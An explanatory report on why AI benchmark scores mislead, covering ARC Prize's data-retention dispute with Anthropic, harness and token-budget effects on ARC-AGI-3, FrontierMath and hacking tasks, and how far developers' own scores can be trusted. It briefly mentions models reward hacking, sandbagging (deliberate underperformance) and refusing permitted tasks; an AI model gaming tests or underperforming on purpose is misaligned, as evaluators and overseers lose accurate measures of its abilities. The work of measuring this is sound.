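The SAT is also easier to protect than an AI benchmark, because students forget most of the questions, while an AI company receives the full text of every question and can store it. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore requires every company whose models it tests to promise not to store the tasks, a policy known as zero data retention. The foundation can't fully check that companies keep this promise. If a company broke the rules, the foundation could withdraw the company's scores, announce the withdrawal publicly, and ban the company from future tests.

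In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on terms that ruled out a promise not to keep test questions. Trusted Intelligence's *Fable 5, why retention is the new normal* explains that Anthropic keeps everything users send to the model for 30 days, even if they have a zero-retention agreement or use the model through another company's cloud service. This is a safety measure, because an attacker may send hundreds of versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through, and a company that looks at each request separately may miss the pattern.

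The foundation refused to run its verified tests on these terms because it would not let its private test set be retained, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. For at least a month, the public had no verified ARC-AGI scores for one of the most capable models on sale. *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto's newsletter article about a rival model released in July, still described Fable as "pending testing".

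Both sides had good reasons. Storing a question for 30 days to look for misuse is very different from training on it, so the risk to the test set was probably small. But the foundation had publicly required zero retention from all companies, and an exception for Anthropic would have made the rule harder to enforce for others.

They have since settled at least part of the matter. The ARC Prize Foundation's table now lists Fable 5, released on 9 June, at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but doesn't explain what changed. Anthropic may have made an exception for the foundation's tests, or the two may have found a way to run them without storing the questions. Fable 5 still has no listed score for ARC-AGI-3, and neither does Fable 5.1, released in September. In its July article, The Decoder cited ARC Prize for a score of around 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models. That figure may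 come from the public games, which would explain why it isn't in the table. Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three tests, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3.

Epoch AI seems to have made a different choice. It published Fable 5's scores on FrontierMath, including the corrected Tier 4, from runs with its standard harness. Unless Anthropic made an exception, it would have kept those private questions on its servers for 30 days.

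## Why can an outside evaluator miss a model's best performance?

A benchmark can have sound, well-guarded questions and still give a score far below what a model could reach. Evaluators call this shortfall under-elicitation. Solving a hard problem without having seen the answer shows that a model has the ability to solve it. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of time, lost track of its earlier work, or had its answer cut off. A score shows what a model achieved with one set-up, so it is usually a lower bound on what the model can do.

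The bound holds only if the successes are genuine, because contamination, reward hacking and lucky guesses can all raise a score above a model's real ability.

### Tools and time limits

A harness for programming tasks determines which commands a model can run, how it edits files and how much of the code it sees at once. In a newsletter post on why benchmark scores are hard to compare, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from China, by up to 15% (presumably percentage points in both cases). The best score on that benchmark rose by only six points in the half-year before OpenAI abandoned it. At that rate, the effect of a change of harness could hide a year's progress or be mistaken for it.

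Plain question-and-answer tests are less sensitive to the set-up. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on the science questions of GPQA Diamond with several prompts and randomness settings. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores varied about as much between runs with the same set-up.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models scored lower in Terminus-2, an open harness, than in Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent, mainly because Terminus-2 made them slower. They used Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. With the default time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

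Time limits affected the other harnesses too. More than half of all failed attempts ran out of time, though the share ranged from 18% in Google's command-line agent to 68% in Anthropic's Claude Code. A score under the default limits therefore reflects both speed and ability. That is fine for a reader who needs fast work, but not for one who wants to know whether a model can do the task at all. Even at the longest limit, where few attempts by the larger models timed out, some tasks went unsolved.

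### Tokens and attempts

Many evaluators limit tokens instead of minutes. To test the effect of a higher limit, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the security firm Irregular and let models use up to 50 million tokens on each of its private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain took about twice as many tokens as the one before. Models released in November 2025 made better use of the extra tokens than older ones did.

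AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour, and billions for a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are the tasks that determine a strong model's time horizon. On AISI's hacking tasks, the best models' time horizon at 80% success rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million.

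Progress also looked faster at the higher limit. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. A forecaster who relies on tests with a low fixed limit may therefore underestimate both how capable current models are and how fast they are improving. But AISI has shown this only for hacking, where an agent can often tell whether an attack has worked and try again.

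*A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) cites a larger effect from another AISI test. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on a simulated cyberattack by "up to 59%", and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI doesn't state whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points, though the wording suggests a relative one. On an exercise with 32 steps, a model that had completed 10 would then complete about 16 if the gain is relative, or about 29 if it is in percentage points.

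*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other subjects show the same pattern by giving six models much larger budgets on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit more than one answer per attempt. In half of the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain over the usual published budget, or over the highest one if published budgets vary.

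| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, hard questions (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

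The FrontierMath result matters most here, because one million tokens is Epoch AI's own limit. It is also the least certain, because the gain varied greatly between models and McFadyen and colleagues had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. Gains on the two programming tests were small, but evaluators already allow millions of tokens there, so tokens could still matter for programming. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within 16,000 tokens. More thinking presumably doesn't help much when a model lacks a medical fact and can't look it up or check its answer.

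The number of answers a model may submit also affects the score. Scores rose by 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam from the first answer to the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 25 points when the software showed them whether each answer was right and 9 when it didn't.

McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's answers was correct, even when the model couldn't identify which one. A score calculated this way may not be a lower bound on useful performance. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The best of several attempts is a fair measure for programming, because a programmer can run the software and keep the version that works, but a patient who gets five different answers has no similar way to test them.

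Many short attempts can't always replace one long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt of ten million tokens on FrontierMath with ten attempts of one million, counting a problem as solved if any of the ten succeeded. On average, the ten short attempts did slightly better, 65% against 63%. But for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were among the newest models in the study, the single long attempt did better. An evaluator who keeps a low token limit and repeats the test may still miss what the best models can do.

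### Faults between the evaluator and the model

An outside evaluator usually reaches a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Developers may offer several APIs with different features. Epoch AI's post cites OpenAI's report of a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer service, between its own API and the standard format that most evaluators use because it works with every company. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that evaluators who choose an API for convenience can get lower scores than the model is capable of.

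Open models add another difficulty because many companies host the same model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each, and kept everything else the same. Every model's scores differed between hosts, some more than others. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived, while others returned empty or unfinished answers. One host never received the setting for how hard the model should think, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

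These faults affected newer models more than established ones. This is awkward for evaluators because people most want a score in the first days after a release, when hosts have had the least time to fix their mistakes.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on published scores. Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries, whereas it normally makes sure that no errors remain in its public results. Retrying helps when a server is busy, but not when a host silently ignores a setting, which an evaluator may notice only when the score looks wrong compared with the developer's.

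The developer's own service would be the natural reference for a model's performance, but Epoch AI says it often gives weaker guarantees about data than other hosts do. An evaluator with secret questions may therefore have to choose between a reliable connection and better protection for those questions.

Refusals also lower scores. If a model declines a task because the task resembles something dangerous, it gets a 0, just as it would for a wrong answer. The evaluator can count the refusals in the transcripts, as OpenAI recommends, but can't tell how many of those tasks the model would have solved. METR's railfree version of GPT-5.6 Sol presumably avoided this problem.

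### What a small organisation can afford

Evaluators know that larger token budgets raise scores, but they have to pay for the extra tokens. Epoch AI limits each FrontierMath attempt to one million tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes. At 660,000 tokens, the model has to submit an answer in its next message, even if it hasn't finished.

Suppose Epoch AI runs GPT-6 Astra on all 326 private problems. According to Willison, Astra costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. Assume that four-fifths of the tokens are input, that every attempt uses its full budget, and that there are no discounts. The cost of a million tokens is then:

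0.8 × $10 + 0.2 × $50 = $18

For one model on one benchmark, a single attempt at each problem would cost about $5,900. With a limit of ten million tokens, it would cost about $58,700. Eight attempts at that limit would cost about $470,000, nearly a tenth of what Epoch AI spent on all its work in 2025.

The real cost could be much lower. AISI's attempts, which had budgets of up to 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If the most expensive attempt used all 50 million tokens, it cost less than $1.20 per million. AISI used older models, and developers often charge less for text a model has already read, which makes up most of the input in a long attempt. At $1.20 per million tokens, one attempt of ten million tokens at each problem would cost about $3,900 in total.

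Epoch AI could also save money by extending only the attempts that reach the token limit, because a model that has already submitted an answer doesn't need more tokens. This would be fairer than restarting failed problems, since a new attempt gives the model another chance to get lucky.

The ARC Prize Foundation limits the cost of each run to $10,000. But it ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 twelve times, at six reasoning levels in each of two harnesses, and every run exceeded that limit. The runs cost from $17,332 to $49,791 each, for a total of about $358,500 at retail prices. The foundation hasn't explained how this fits its policy. It accepts free credits from developers, so it may not have paid the full price.

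Astra's run in the plain harness at maximum reasoning cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. Under the $10,000 cap, the foundation could have paid for only 21 of them.

Cost also limits how long a model can play. For each level, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) allows an agent five times as many actions as a typical successful person needs, and then stops it. The score for a level is roughly:

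level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

The foundation considers the loss from stopping an agent negligible, because an agent would earn only 4% for a level if it took five times as many actions as a person. But agents have to complete the levels in order, so a stopped agent also loses the later levels, which count for more. In a five-level game, an agent stopped on the second level can score at most one-fifteenth of the total, or about 7%. It might have worked out the rules a few moves later and played the remaining levels well.

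The foundation also publishes results from single runs rather than averages. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified from three models and two harnesses. A model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set has only 55 games, compared with 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, so luck could affect its scores more, at least for models that score in the middle of the range.

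Evaluators with little money have to decide which results are worth paying for. France's national institute for AI evaluation advises them to first work out which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They can then start with a cheap test and test more thoroughly if it finds something. This works well if the cheap test gives some sign of the ability, but it would have failed for the hacking tasks that models solved only after ten million tokens.

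### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it decided to give every model the same short instructions and no tools. It wanted to measure how well a model copes with an unfamiliar game, and it argued that testing with a specially built harness would partly measure the intelligence of the harness's builders.

The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% both ways. These results show that the model could read the screen and play well when given a good strategy, but that the strategy didn't carry over to the other game. The foundation chose these two games as examples, but it reports the same split between very high and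 very low results across the set.

In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the plain harness was causing its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to fail. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model reasoned privately before each move, but the harness then discarded that reasoning. The model could still see its moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the thinking behind them. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to delete the oldest part.

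OpenAI changed both. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the earlier record. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI ran this test itself, and anyone could practise on the games. But both scores come from the same model and games, so familiarity with them is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

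The foundation's own results for GPT-6 Astra in September gave stronger evidence. It ran the model on the semi-private games with its plain Standard harness and with its Provider Adapter harness, which has the same two features that OpenAI had added for Sol. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs below, with the costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
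|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six runs, and those two runs used different levels of reasoning. With maximum reasoning in both harnesses, the gap is 36 points. At every reasoning level, Astra scored higher and cost less in the Provider Adapter than in the Standard harness. Its score in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning was also higher than its score in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning.

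One odd result supports OpenAI's explanation. In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. With private reasoning switched off, a model may do more of its reasoning in its visible replies, which the harness keeps, whereas brief private reasoning is lost after every move. The foundation doesn't offer this explanation, and each figure comes from a single run, but a gap of nearly 18 points seems unlikely to be luck.

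Many readers saw only one of Astra's two scores. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between that 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% on the same harness. That is still a very large improvement in two months, but comparing 99.9% with 7.8% credited the model with a gain that came partly from the harness.

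### A fixed harness or a tuned one?

OpenAI's guidance for evaluators separates two claims that people often make from the same score. To support the claim that a model can do a certain kind of task, OpenAI recommends strong elicitation, which means using the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. To support the claim that one model is better than another, it recommends a controlled comparison, with the same tasks, scoring and budget for both, and either a shared harness or a small set of harnesses that the evaluator picks in advance. OpenAI gives METR's time horizons as a good example of a controlled comparison. When METR changed its tasks and software in January, it retested models so that readers could still compare them.

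This distinction settles part of the disagreement over ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's Standard harness was suitable for comparing models, but a low score in it was weak evidence that a model couldn't learn the games. The foundation also concludes from the Standard harness that a future AGI should be able to solve the games by deciding for itself what to write down. Testing for that is legitimate, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know what a model can do at work, where its developer's memory features will normally be on.

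A fixed, open harness lets outsiders read the code, repeat the test and compare this year's models with last year's. But the same harness can hold some models back more than others. For example, a harness that discards private reasoning does more harm to models trained to rely on it. Epoch AI also finds that the choice of harness matters more for weaker models, so a poor one could widen the measured gap between weak and strong models.

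Using one developer's product as the shared harness doesn't remove the problem. OpenAI suggests that Codex, whose code is open, could be used to compare models from different companies, and it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex when they test its own models. The baseline is sensible because many customers use those models in Codex. But using Codex to compare companies would probably favour OpenAI. GPT-5.4 scored 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2 under the normal time limits, and there is no reason to expect the same gain for a model that another company trained to work with different tools.

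A harness tuned by the developer should bring the model closer to its best performance, but it is harder for outsiders to check. In the Provider Adapter, for example, the ARC Prize Foundation can't read the reasoning that Astra carries from one move to the next. A developer could also tune a harness to the benchmark. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks repeated small changes that raise the score without making the model more useful elsewhere.

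Evaluators can test for this by running the harness, unchanged, on tasks that its designers haven't seen. With the adapter, Astra scored nearly 100% on unpublished games. OpenAI also uses the same two features in ChatGPT and Codex, so it probably didn't design them for ARC's puzzles. The foundation's concern applies much more to the harness that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% on one game but didn't help on another. OpenAI's argument for the adapter is therefore good, even though the company had an interest in replacing a low score.

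The foundation has accepted much of it. In April it planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, but since September its policy has been to report both results. This seems to be the best available approach, because readers can use the Standard score to compare companies and the other score to judge what a model can do with its normal memory. A large gap between the two is also a sign that models with only a Standard score may be better than they look.

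But a pair of scores leaves out the budget. AISI recommends publishing a curve that shows how the score rises with the number of tokens. If the curve is flat at the end, more tokens probably won't help with that harness. If it is still rising, the last score is only a lower bound. The ARC Prize Foundation plots scores against dollars, which makes models from different companies easier to compare, because companies count tokens differently. However, prices fall over time, so a chart in dollars doesn't separate improvements in the models from price cuts.

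When a model can try a task many times, cost per success may be a more useful measure. AISI's attempts cost about $10 each, so if a model succeeds once in 20 attempts, each success costs about $200. Its benchmark score would be 5%, which looks like failure, but $200 is cheap for a job that would take a specialist several days. The calculation works only if someone can recognise the successful attempt without paying a specialist to examine all 20.

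A full set of curves for every model and harness would be too expensive for most independent evaluators. A reasonable compromise is to test every model with one fixed harness and a moderate budget, then spend the remaining money on strong elicitation for the few best models. The fixed tests would show the trend, and the extra tests would show how far those scores fall below what the best models can do. Newer models gain more from large budgets, so this gap may change, and evaluators would need to repeat the extra tests regularly.

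Two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score and made the test cheaper, and any customer could have switched them on. OpenAI found the problem because it knew how it had trained the model to retain its earlier work. An outside evaluator would have needed more than money to find it.

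## Can developers' own scores be trusted, and what should they report?

Developers know how to get the best performance from their models, but they also gain the most from a high score. The most direct evidence on whether they exaggerate comes from Epoch AI, which compared published scores for eight developers' models on GPQA Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, with its own results for the same models. It found no significant difference for any of them.

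For each developer, Epoch AI took the best model released from 2023 to 2025 that it had tested itself. It then measured the gap between the developer's score and its own in standard errors. A standard error is the typical amount by which Epoch AI's score might be off by chance.

z = (published score − Epoch AI's score) / standard error

If only chance separated the two scores, z would fall outside −2 to 2 about 5% of the time. All eight results were between −1 and 1. Three of them are below. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

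| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.32 |

Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another evaluator that the company had endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers did publish, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference is 1.1 points. That may be luck, since seven coin tosses split at least six to one about one time in eight. The developers may also have used slightly better settings.

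The test would miss modest exaggeration. GPT-5's published score would have had to exceed Epoch AI's by about 4.3 points for the difference to count as significant, and Claude Opus 4.1's by about 6.3 points.

Epoch AI could probably have used a stricter test. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and Epoch AI runs most models on it 16 times, so chance variation in a model's answers should account for less than one point of the standard error. The rest must come mostly from which questions happen to be in the test. The developers used the same questions, so this affected both scores alike. Comparing the answers question by question would reveal smaller gaps, but Epoch AI would need the individual answers from the developers' runs to do that.

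The comparison also covers only one model per developer, on a benchmark that is simple to run. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got 55%, give or take 3 percentage points, over 16 runs. By the same calculation, z is 3.3, and chance would produce a gap this large about once in a thousand tries. Epoch AI believes it and Anthropic used different settings, but couldn't say which ones differed, because organisations that publish scores often leave out the prompt and the temperature (how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words).

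A reliable score on one benchmark is also weak evidence that a developer's other scores are reliable. Llama 4 Maverick's GPQA score is consistent with Epoch AI's, but BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Meta admitted in April 2025 to promoting benchmark scores from a different version of a model than the one it gave to developers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the Llama 4 results, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

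### Why o3's scores fell

The best-known gap between a developer's score and an independent one is on FrontierMath. In December 2024, OpenAI reported a score of just over 25% for its o3 model, when other companies' models scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

OpenAI had given some warning, though most people remembered the 25% figure. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in the December livestream that the result came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used an unusual amount of computation on each problem. BusinessGhana reports that OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure, which matched what Epoch AI later found.

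At least four things may have differed between the two tests: the problems, the harness, the amount of computing and the model itself.

The difference in problem sets can't explain the whole gap. OpenAI used a set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290. A quarter of OpenAI's set is 45 problems. If the later set still contained those 45 and the released model could solve them, it would have scored at least 15% there, even if it had failed every new problem.

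The harness is harder to assess. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful one, but could only guess.

The ARC Prize Foundation's tests of both versions of o3 provide better evidence about the computing and the model. On the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the December preview scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports.

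OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that it had released a different model from the preview. It had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and customers could not buy as much computing as the preview had used. It had also trained the preview, but not the released model, directly on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. That training might explain part of the drop on ARC-AGI-1 but is unlikely to explain the drop on FrontierMath. The change of model and the reduction in computing affected both benchmarks, so together they probably explain most of the gap in FrontierMath scores. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate their effects, because no one published a score for the preview with the released model's amount of computing.

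The foundation ran the December test itself, on unpublished tasks, so the score was independent. The score still gave customers the wrong idea of the model they would be able to buy. An independent test can't prevent this if the developer changes the model afterwards.

In April, the foundation avoided a different mistake, which was to publish a misleadingly high score for the released o3. At high reasoning effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. That figure is close to the preview's best score, but it's inflated because the model tended to finish the easier tasks first. If the missing answers count as failures, the score is only about 30%. The foundation described the problem and left the result off its leaderboard, though a company in a hurry to launch might have been tempted to publish the 82%.

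### Set-ups that change from launch to launch

Developers also change how they run a benchmark from one model to the next. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that OpenAI has since abandoned, Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, Anthropic used all 500 problems, removed the planning tool and turned off the model's reasoning. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged the results of 25 attempts at each problem. For Opus 4.7, it averaged five attempts. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI used 477 of the problems and averaged four attempts.

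Averaging more attempts makes a score steadier but shouldn't systematically raise or lower it, while reasoning and extra tools can change what the model is able to do. Leaving out problems can also change the score. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 problems could score anywhere from 76% to 81% on the full 500, depending on how it does on the other 23. Progress on this benchmark was so slow near the end that a difference that size could decide which company appeared to be ahead.

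Scores can change after a launch. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% in the first copy, 78% by late afternoon and 83% the next day. OpenAI's page has since returned to 87.8%. On the 41 private problems, these scores correspond to 36, 32, 34 and 36 solved. Astra's score stayed at 97.6%, so its lead over Fable 5.1 doubled for a few hours.

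OpenAI also changed Astra's reported rate on an internal hallucination test, which measures how often a model makes things up, from 4.2% to 2%, and then restored the original figure. It told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said developers are usually still adjusting the model and the test settings in the last days before a launch.

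The changes don't clearly show an attempt to mislead. OpenAI raised two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test, which narrowed Astra's lead, and it later reversed several of the changes that had favoured Astra. But readers couldn't judge this, because they would have needed archived copies just to know that the numbers had changed. Chen proposes that a company that revises a score should say what changed in the test.

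### Dividing the work

Developers know how to run their models well, but readers have good reason to want someone else to grade the results. One solution is to split the work. An independent body writes the questions and keeps the answers, the developer runs its model with the best set-up it can find, and the independent body then grades and publishes the results.

This would save the independent body much of the cost of running the model and prevent some mistakes. While testing GPT-5, Epoch AI found that a bug had set the model to medium reasoning effort instead of high. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports corrected scores of 27% at high effort and 25% at medium. Raising the token limit tenfold increased the medium score to 29%. OpenAI would probably have noticed both problems sooner, since it knows how its model normally behaves.

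OpenAI and Epoch AI have already shared the work in a similar way. OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent 16 times on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3, and Epoch AI graded the answers. The agent solved about 27% of the problems in a single run, and 49% at least once in 16 runs. It solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's collection of runs had solved. Epoch AI thinks this is because the agent was the only model that could search the web. OpenAI's runs therefore revealed an ability that Epoch AI's own tests had missed.

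But OpenAI already had the answers to most of those problems. A company with the answers could look through 16 attempts at each problem and submit a correct one if there was one, which would raise the score from 27% to 49%. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and Epoch AI received all 16 runs. Still, because a company could do this, only the grader should have the answers. A company without them would have to choose among attempts another way, such as by majority vote, which its customers could also do.

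The closest thing to a proper division of work would use only the problems whose solutions Epoch AI withholds. In the original Tiers 1 to 3, OpenAI had all 290 questions but only 237 of the solutions, according to Epoch AI. A test on the other 53 could go like this:

1. OpenAI names the exact model, harness, token limit and number of runs. It also agrees that Epoch AI will publish the result, whatever it is.
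2. OpenAI runs the model and sends Epoch AI one answer to each problem, in the form of a short Python function, with a full transcript of the model's work.
3. Epoch AI runs the functions and compares the results with its stored answers. Suppose 40 are correct, which is a score of 75%.
4. Epoch AI runs the same model in its own standard harness, where it solves, say, 34 problems, or 64%.
5. Epoch AI publishes both scores with the settings for each.

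The 11-point gap in this example would show readers roughly how much OpenAI's set-up adds. Epoch AI could also compare scores on the withheld problems and the other 237, as it did for GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. A leak would produce a gap in that direction, but Epoch AI found that the difference wasn't statistically significant. With only 53 withheld problems, a gap would have to be about 15 points to be significant, so this check can detect only a large advantage.

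An evaluator that can run the developer's harness should normally do so, because it can then see the whole test. The ARC Prize Foundation did this with OpenAI's memory features. Dividing the work makes more sense when the developer won't share its harness, the model isn't available outside the company, or the runs cost more than the evaluator can afford.

### What could still go wrong

Keeping the answers secret doesn't stop a company from working them out. OpenAI has long had the 53 FrontierMath questions whose solutions Epoch AI withholds. If each took a mathematician a day, one person could solve them all in under eleven weeks. The company could also run its models on each question many times and take the most common answer as probably correct. It could then train a new model on these answers.

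The best protection is for the evaluator to send new questions at the start of each test and ask for the answers soon afterwards. That leaves little time for people to solve the problems or for the developer to train on them. But each set of questions could be used for only one test, or a few tests on the same day, and good questions are expensive. The evaluator would also need the transcripts, because an answer alone doesn't show whether the model or a member of staff produced it. It could also pick a few problems and watch the developer run them again.

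A company could also run the test many times and submit only its best result. The agreement in step 1 prevents this only if the evaluator grades either every run or one run that the company names in advance.

A company may want to hide a bad score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of ten governments and the institutes that work for them. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down their planned experiments, and even draft their reports, before they get the model. If the evaluator also published a list of the tests it had agreed to run, readers would notice when a result was missing. But they wouldn't know if a company had first tested its model privately on similar questions and agreed to a public test only because it expected to do well.

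Companies never release some of their models. Epoch AI reports only on models it can run itself, so it has no results of its own for PaLM and Gopher, two older models it cites as having been used only inside their companies. Dividing the work could give the public a score for such a model, which would be valuable to forecasters who want to know what AI companies have already built, but nobody outside the company could repeat the test. The evaluator should label the score as belonging to an unreleased model and test again if the company releases a version. Customers would then be less likely to mistake the first score for the product's score, as many did with o3.

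### What a report should state

Three organisations have recently published advice on what an evaluation report should contain. OpenAI published its list in May 2026. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation and science department (ISED), covers developers as well as outside evaluators. The International Network's guide covers tests that software grades.

The table shows which details each of them asks evaluators to record or report.

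| Detail | OpenAI | ISED | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens, attempts and cost | Yes | Not listed | Reasoning effort and attempts |
| Margin of error | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Set-ups tried and rejected | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Checks for cheating by the model | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
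| Conflicts of interest | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

OpenAI asks for the most detail about the budget, including how long a run takes and, where relevant, the expected cost per success. It also asks evaluators to report how they checked for contamination, refusals and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. These details matter most for long tasks, where models have more opportunities to take shortcuts and a larger budget can change the result. The International Network leaves such tasks to other guides.

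An evaluator could follow OpenAI's whole list without disclosing that the developer had paid for the benchmark, which was the central complaint about FrontierMath. ISED, by contrast, asks evaluators to disclose any relationship with the developer.

ISED also recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every score. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval from 74% to 89%. The same kind of calculation for Fable 5.1's 36 correct answers out of 41 gives roughly 74% to 95%. All three scores OpenAI listed for Fable 5.1 during the launch are within that range. Showing the interval beside them would have given readers less reason to treat any of them as exact.

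The International Network gives the most useful advice on tuning, which is to choose prompts and settings on one group of questions and report the score on another. Otherwise, an evaluator that tries many prompts and settings may end up with some that happen to suit the test questions. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, that would leave only 8 to 12 private problems for the score. For a benchmark this small, it would be better to tune on other problems entirely.

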